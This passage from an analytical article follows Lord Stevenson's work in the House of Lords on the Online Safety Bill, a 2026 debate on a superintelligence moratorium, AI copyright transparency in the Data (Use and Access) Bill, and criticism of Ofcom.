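| Ministers' power to direct Ofcom on its codes of practice | Remove or limit it | Rewrote the power in an amendment that Stevenson signed |
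| Fast-growing services | Let Ofcom apply extra duties provisionally | Refused, saying this would bypass due process |
| Private messages | Independent judicial approval before Ofcom could require companies to scan them | Refused |
| Harm from design | Recognise it separately from harm caused by content | Resisted, and lost a vote |

Stevenson also signed a government amendment giving Ofcom 18 months to submit its first main codes of practice, though Ofcom could extend this if necessary. Parkinson called the deadline a backstop, not a target.

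The vote on design came on 10 July. Kidron wanted the bill to recognise that features of a service could harm children whatever content they saw. Stevenson thought a vote would be "ridiculous" when the two sides were so close, and appealed to Parkinson to guarantee more time for a settlement. He also had a three-line whip, the strongest instruction a party gives its members to attend and vote. Kidron pressed her amendment and won by 240 votes to 168, according to Church in Parliament (2023), a website that follows the bishops' work in Parliament. Labour still defeated the government two days later, despite Stevenson's offer, when peers passed an amendment on animal torture content from his colleague Baroness Merron by 211 to 171, according to the same site.

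Stevenson's reluctance to force a vote may have limited what he achieved on private messages. The Online Safety Bill let Ofcom require companies to use technology to find child sexual abuse material, and critics feared that this would undermine encryption. Stevenson proposed a judicial check modelled on Britain's surveillance laws but said he would not push it to a vote. He asked Parkinson to delay the government's own solution, a report by a technical expert, to allow further talks before third reading. Parkinson refused. Clement-Jones had promised Liberal Democrat support if Stevenson called a vote on his amendments. The Liberal Democrats instead forced a vote on their own proposal, a review by the Information Commissioner, and lost by 178 to 70 (UK Parliament, *Online Safety Bill*, 2023).

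A Labour three-line whip might have made that vote much closer. But Stevenson had told the House that none of the amendments struck quite the right balance, which is a respectable reason not to force one through.

According to UK Parliament, the Commons responded to the Lords' changes on 13 September, and the bill became law on 26 October. The Lords accepted the Commons version on 19 September without another round, so Stevenson's prediction about ping-pong was very nearly right. Parkinson admitted he had been sceptical in February and credited the tone Stevenson had set. Stevenson said some people had feared that cooperation would stifle debate, but he thought it had improved it, though he was judging his own idea. The Conservative peer Lord Moylan, who thought the bill gave too little weight to free speech, remarked on Labour's readiness to help it pass.

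### How much of this was Stevenson's doing?

Ministers thank almost everyone at the end of a long bill, so their thanks are a poor guide to individual contributions. At third reading, Parkinson named Stevenson alongside Merron and Lord Knight, who shared the Labour front bench with him (Parallel Parliament, *Online Safety Bill Debate*, 2023). He also said that he considered Kidron a front-bencher for the crossbenches and that she had worked on many of the issues long before the bill arrived.

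The names on the amendments are more informative, but they show no single pattern. Merron co-signed the government's changes on tools that let adults filter what they see, and Knight co-signed one about information on children who had died. Lord Hope, a crossbencher and retired judge, first proposed the definition of freedom of expression. The Conservative Baroness Fraser tabled it again, and both Stevenson and Parkinson signed it, as Iptegrity's *Online Safety Bill* explains. Stevenson also joined a Conservative and a Liberal Democrat in sponsoring an amendment to show whether an account's owner had verified their identity, according to the campaign group Clean Up the Internet.

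Stevenson did not always speak for his party. On 17 July he moved to the back benches to speak on researchers' access to data, because he had not cleared everything in his speech with his colleagues.

Pressure also came from outside the chamber. *Strengthening the user empowerment tools in The Online Safety Bill* (Woods, Perrin and Walsh, 2023) describes many of the government's July amendments as responses to cross-party pressure in committee. It was written for Carnegie UK, a foundation that had itself been briefing peers, including Stevenson. Bereaved parents followed the debates from the public gallery. Parkinson also had to win over his own side, which Stevenson later said took long and difficult negotiations.

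Stevenson's part is easiest to follow in the purposes clause, but even that began as a committee's recommendation, and government lawyers wrote the final wording. Kidron or Clement-Jones could have moved the April amendment if he had not. His contribution was probably the bargain around it, since a minister facing a hostile front bench would have had less reason to put an opponent's name beside his own.

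Stevenson can more plausibly be credited personally with the "Parkinson rule". On 19 July he moved an amendment to stop ministers using certain powers under the act until a select committee had examined their draft regulations and reported. He was copying what he called the "Grimstone rule", a promise about parliamentary scrutiny that he credited to the earlier Trade Bill and named after the trade minister, Lord Grimstone. He told the House that he did not intend to press the amendment and wanted commitments from the minister instead.

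Parkinson refused to give committees a formal role in the process, but promised to tell them when consultations opened and, where possible, to show them draft regulations early. Stevenson said this was exactly what he had wanted. The joint committee had suggested closer parliamentary oversight, but the tactic and the name came from Stevenson. The concession was one of the weakest he won, because the act does not oblige later ministers to honour it.

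## Views on AI, copyright and regulators since July 2024: the speeches

Under a Labour government, Stevenson has been free to criticise ministers from his own party. He set out his views on AI regulation most directly on 29 January 2026, in a short Lords debate on superintelligent AI, AI that would far exceed human ability across all domains. His Labour colleague Lord Hunt of Kings Heath had asked whether the government planned to propose an international moratorium on developing it. Speakers had about four minutes each, which may be why Stevenson said much more about problems than remedies.

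Stevenson began by asking the minister to confirm that the government had no plan to suppress the development of superintelligence (Parallel Parliament, 2026). He said that inquiry and discovery are "deeply ingrained in the human psyche", and he thought the key question was how to regulate AI. This is a weak reply to Hunt, who told the House he was no Luddite and wanted to restrain one kind of AI development, not research in general.

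Ofcom already regulates online services, but Stevenson doubted that it could take on superintelligence as well. He said many peers felt that Ofcom had yet to meet the high expectations behind the Online Safety Act. He partly blamed the act's structure, which requires Ofcom to work through codes of practice. These lack the authority of primary legislation, take too long to develop and often face legal challenge, or the fear of it. He also thought Ofcom already had too much to do. Any new system would have to deal with transnational companies, and he saw little chance of countries agreeing on an approach, let alone creating a body that could enforce one.

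His pessimism about international agreement weakens the case for a moratorium, but it is a problem for regulation too. Britain can set conditions for services offered to British users, as it does under the Online Safety Act. It has much less control over what a company builds abroad, and the worst dangers Hunt described, such as engineered biological weapons, would threaten Britain even if they arose in another country.

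### The regulators' forum and the Glasgow research

Stevenson then turned to the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, through which Ofcom works with the competition, data protection and financial regulators. The forum exists because digital services rarely fall within one regulator's remit. CREATe's *The Political Economy of Digital Regulation* (2025) gives the example of an app store, which can raise privacy, consumer protection, competition and intellectual property issues at once.

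Stevenson accepted that the forum did some good, but compared it to a think tank. He said it had no statutory backing, its members did not have to work together, and they could not share powers when action was needed. He was right about its legal position. The DRCF's founding paper, *Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum*, describes a non-statutory body that makes no decisions and gives its members no formal advice or direction.

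He credited CREATe, a research centre at Glasgow University, with recent discussions on the subject and referred the minister to one of its publications. The University of Glasgow (2026) later identified the publication as *Rethinking the Public Sphere and the Regulatory Turn* (2025), an interview with the Glasgow academic Philip Schlesinger that had first appeared in Chinese. Schlesinger thinks that digital platforms have ruptured the reasoned public debate that democracies relied on, and he discusses bodies like the forum as part of a new style of regulation. Stevenson seems to have consulted the interview's summary when he wrote his speech, because it describes platforms disrupting "traditional media ecosystems" and he used the same phrase about AI.

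The research is about how regulators cope with digital services, so it supports Stevenson's remarks about the forum better than those about superintelligence, though Schlesinger is more positive about the forum than Stevenson is. In *Researching the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF)*, Schlesinger and Kretschmer agree that it is not a free-standing regulator but call it a "notable innovatory model", and they note that Australia, Canada, the Netherlands and Ireland have adopted related models. That shows other governments like the idea, but it doesn't settle whether a forum without powers could handle a serious dispute with an AI company.

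Stevenson asked the minister to say more about the government's plans, which he hoped would support economic growth and build on the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models. He did not say what should replace the present arrangements, and he did not propose a new regulator or statutory powers for the forum.

### The case for a moratorium, and the minister's reply

Hunt argued that AI companies were racing towards superintelligence because each feared being overtaken, so none would slow down alone. He conceded that it was a bad time to propose treaties, but said that the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to cut nuclear weapons during the Cold War and that nearly every country had ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention.

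He also borrowed an example from the Conservative peer Baroness Harding. The Warnock committee, which advised on fertility treatment, proposed a 14-day limit on experiments with human embryos when scientists could keep embryos alive for only two days. This answers Stevenson better than the treaties do, because Britain set the rule without waiting for other countries and it later influenced them. If codes of practice are as slow as Stevenson says, that is another reason to start early.

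Lord Tarassenko, a crossbencher, was as doubtful as Stevenson about stopping development. After talking to colleagues at the AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, he had concluded that a moratorium would be unenforceable. He supported Harding's proposal for a commission on the ethics of superintelligence. He also wanted the government to consult on regulating artificial general intelligence, a less advanced stage that he thought the next generation of models would probably reach. He said the consultation should consider whether to put the AI Security Institute on a statutory footing and compel companies to open their models for safety testing, which was then voluntary.

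Lord Markham, a Conservative, feared that a one-sided moratorium would let North Korea or a terrorist group develop the technology first, since AI development is easier to hide than a nuclear programme. Clement-Jones, by contrast, criticised ministers for regulating how people use AI when, he said, the danger lay in its development: "You cannot regulate the use of something more intelligent than the regulator". His criticism also applies to Stevenson's speech, which was about finding the right regulator and did not say when in a system's development that regulator should step in.

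Baroness Lloyd of Effra, replying for the government, defended its policy of having existing regulators oversee most AI at the point of use. She told Stevenson that Ofcom had recruited expert online safety teams and was getting the resources to do more. She cited the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum as one way of preparing regulators for AI, but did not respond to his point that it had no powers. She declined to speculate about legislation.

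Lloyd did not mention a moratorium, but she said that being competitive in AI would keep Britain safest. Hersey (2026), in *UK govt counters AI superintelligence moratorium call with strategic safety push*, took this as a dismissal of Hunt's proposal, which seems a fair reading. Five days later another minister, Lord Leong, told peers that the government would legislate "where necessary", according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Superintelligence Debate* (2026). Stevenson got the answer he wanted about suppressing research but very little about regulation.

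### Personal data and scraping

Ministers had sounded firmer about legislation in November 2024. Stevenson and others raised AI regulation at the second reading of the Data (Use and Access) Bill, and the minister, Baroness Jones of Whitchurch, said the government was committed to legislating for companies that develop the most powerful AI systems. Clement-Jones complained that the government had produced neither a consultation nor a draft bill by the time of Hunt's debate.

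The data bill covered data protection, digital identity and several public registers. Stevenson's main concern, in the speech published in Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL] Debate* (2024), was that a bill meant to boost growth might weaken the protection of personal data. Recent laws had given new powers to Ofcom and the Competition and Markets Authority. He wanted the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, to become a "third leg" of similar strength, with each of the three doing its own job, and thought the bill had missed the chance to achieve this.

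He also worried that the bill might loosen the rules on how companies could use NHS medical data, because its definition of scientific research included private and commercial work. Jones answered by describing different clauses, on technical standards for health IT, which she said did not affect decisions about whether to share data. Officials had assured Stevenson that the research clauses only clarified existing law, but Kidron said in committee that she had read briefings from 14 law firms and that every one described the change as a loosening or broadening.

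On copyright, Stevenson said UK law was "absolutely clear" that developers needed a licence to mine text or data for training AI models. He asked why the government was not doing more to stop "theft of intellectual property on a mass scale". The Competition and Markets Authority had indicated at a meeting the day before that it was not the right body to enforce intellectual property law, and he asked which body was.

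When Jones did not answer directly, Stevenson interrupted to ask whether owners would simply have to go to court. She promised more details in due course. He tried again, saying that AI companies were not paying for the material "but just taking it", and Kidron joined in.

The government had inherited this dispute from the Conservatives. Out-Law News' *AI concerns punctuate UK data bill debate* reports that they had tried to get AI firms and the creative industries to agree a voluntary code, and gave up earlier in 2024. A lawyer quoted in the article thought it optimistic to expect the data bill to resolve the matter. But Stevenson's question about enforcement was practical, because even if the law was as clear as he said, an author or newspaper could not easily sue without knowing which company had copied its work.

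### The compromise on transparency

Kidron's amendments sought to require transparency about the material used to train AI. The Commons repeatedly rejected them, and by 2 June 2025 AI and copyright was the only issue left on the bill, a minister told peers (Westminster Brief's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]* (2025)).

Stevenson backed her latest motion two days later. He had missed the earlier rounds of ping-pong but had kept in touch by WhatsApp with a group working on the issue. The group was starting to split, and he joked that Lord Knight had "traitorously" decided to return to the government's side.

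He did not think Kidron's motion was ideal. The rules of ping-pong had forced her to table something slightly different from the amendment he preferred, which the group had already suggested, only to receive "short shrift". His preferred amendment would have given ministers a power to require transparency by regulations (detailed rules made under an existing act, without a new bill), with no deadline and no requirement to wait for a consultation. Ministers would judge when to act, and Stevenson stressed that he trusted his own government to do so. He thought wider questions of copyright could wait, and hoped that a win for Kidron would give the Commons a chance to propose this compromise.

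The proposal's main weakness was that ministers might never have used the power. Stevenson knew this could happen, because his own press amendment had never come into force. Still, with the power already in law, the creative industries would not have had to wait for another bill.

The government objected that it wanted to analyse the 11,500 responses to a consultation on AI and copyright before considering any change in the law. This is a reasonable argument against imposing a duty at once, but it is much less convincing against Stevenson's version, since ministers could have taken the power, finished reading the responses and then decided what to require.

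The Earl of Devon, quoted in Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]*, supported the copyright amendments and thanked Stevenson, among others, for his work. But he doubted that new law was strictly necessary, because he thought existing copyright law would be enough if people were patient.

Peers backed Kidron, but the Commons removed her provision again. In the next round, according to Westminster Brief, the government offered a cross-party working group and an update to Parliament within six months of the bill's passing. The crossbencher and composer Lord Berkeley of Knighton proposed that AI firms should publicly state which copyright works they used without a licence. The government chief whip complained that the last four rounds of ping-pong had taken nine and a half hours, more than a fifth of the time spent on the bill.

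By July the act was newly in force without the transparency duty, according to Barrio's *Shaping the Shape-Shifters* (2025). Stevenson had offered to take part in any talks, as he had on the Online Safety Bill. The minister had been willing to rewrite that bill in 2023, but two years later the government had decided to wait, and Stevenson's offer from its own back benches did not change its mind.

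### Ofcom and the evidence on children's safety

Stevenson's other recent contributions on online safety are harder to establish. An online archive of UK Parliament debates links him to sittings on two sets of Online Safety Act regulations in 2025. The July sitting dealt with "super-complaints", which organisations can bring to Ofcom about wider problems, and the September sitting dealt with how to calculate companies' worldwide revenue. The archive also links him to three debates on the Crime and Policing Bill in March 2026.

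The archive does not reliably identify speakers. It prints Baroness Foster's words from the superintelligence debate and Clement-Jones's from 4 June 2025 under Stevenson's name, so its extracts from the other debates are poor evidence of his opinions. The dates suggest that he remained interested in the subject, but they do not show which changes he supported.

His criticism of Ofcom in January 2026 is better documented. He was partly responsible for the system he was criticising, because he had helped to pass the Online Safety Act. The Act included a deadline for Ofcom's first codes, so some delay was planned.

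In the Communications and Digital Committee's *The Online Safety Act* (2026), an evidence session held on 3 November, the chair told witnesses that Ofcom had found no significant change in children's exposure to harmful content nine months after the act's child safety duties came into force. This supports Stevenson's view that the act had yet to meet expectations, but it gives little indication of the cause, and nine months is a short time to judge a new system.

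Sir Jeremy Wright, the culture secretary when the government first proposed the law, told the committee that a flat figure might mean Ofcom was keeping pace with multiplying harms. But he thought the act allowed more action than the regulator was prepared to take. Damian Collins, who had chaired the joint committee on the draft bill, argued that Ofcom was reading the act too narrowly. He said Ofcom had denied in its written evidence that platforms had to look for illegal content proactively, although the act gave them a duty to prevent access to it. Lorna Woods, an academic whose work had shaped the act, pointed out that Ofcom's codes concentrated on measures specifically mentioned in the law, such as age checks and taking content down. She added that enforcement was only just beginning.

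Wright and Collins complained that Ofcom was too cautious, and put more of the blame on it than Stevenson had. He had called the problem partly structural, because the act makes Ofcom work through codes. Ofcom could become bolder on its own, but only Parliament could change the structure. All three had helped to make the law, so they had reason to blame Ofcom rather than the act, as Wright more or less admitted. Stevenson's willingness to criticise the act is therefore worth taking seriously.

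Graham Smith, who writes about internet law and has long criticised the act, agrees in *Can the Online Safety Act be fixed?* (2026) that the structure is slow but gives reasons for it. He quotes Ofcom's explanation that it must consult, gather robust evidence, respect human rights law and hear from companies before it decides. The act also requires codes to be clear and detailed enough for providers to know what to do. Smith regards this as a basic requirement of the rule of law, which protects users' freedom of expression as well as companies.

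Faster regulation would burden small services in particular. The government estimated that the act would cover 25,000 British providers, 80 per cent of them with fewer than ten employees. Critics already complain that it threatens small, low-risk forums, users' privacy and lawful speech. Stevenson's speech in January covered only the opposite complaint, that regulation was too slow and too weak.

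Ofcom's workload is likely to grow. Smith notes that ministers can now extend the Online Safety Act to AI-generated illegal content through regulations, and that a ban on social media for under-16s is coming. On 8 September, the culture secretary, Lisa Nandy, announced further steps to protect children online, according to Hansard's *Online Safety* (2026). Stevenson does not appear to have commented publicly on these plans or on Ofcom's findings about children.
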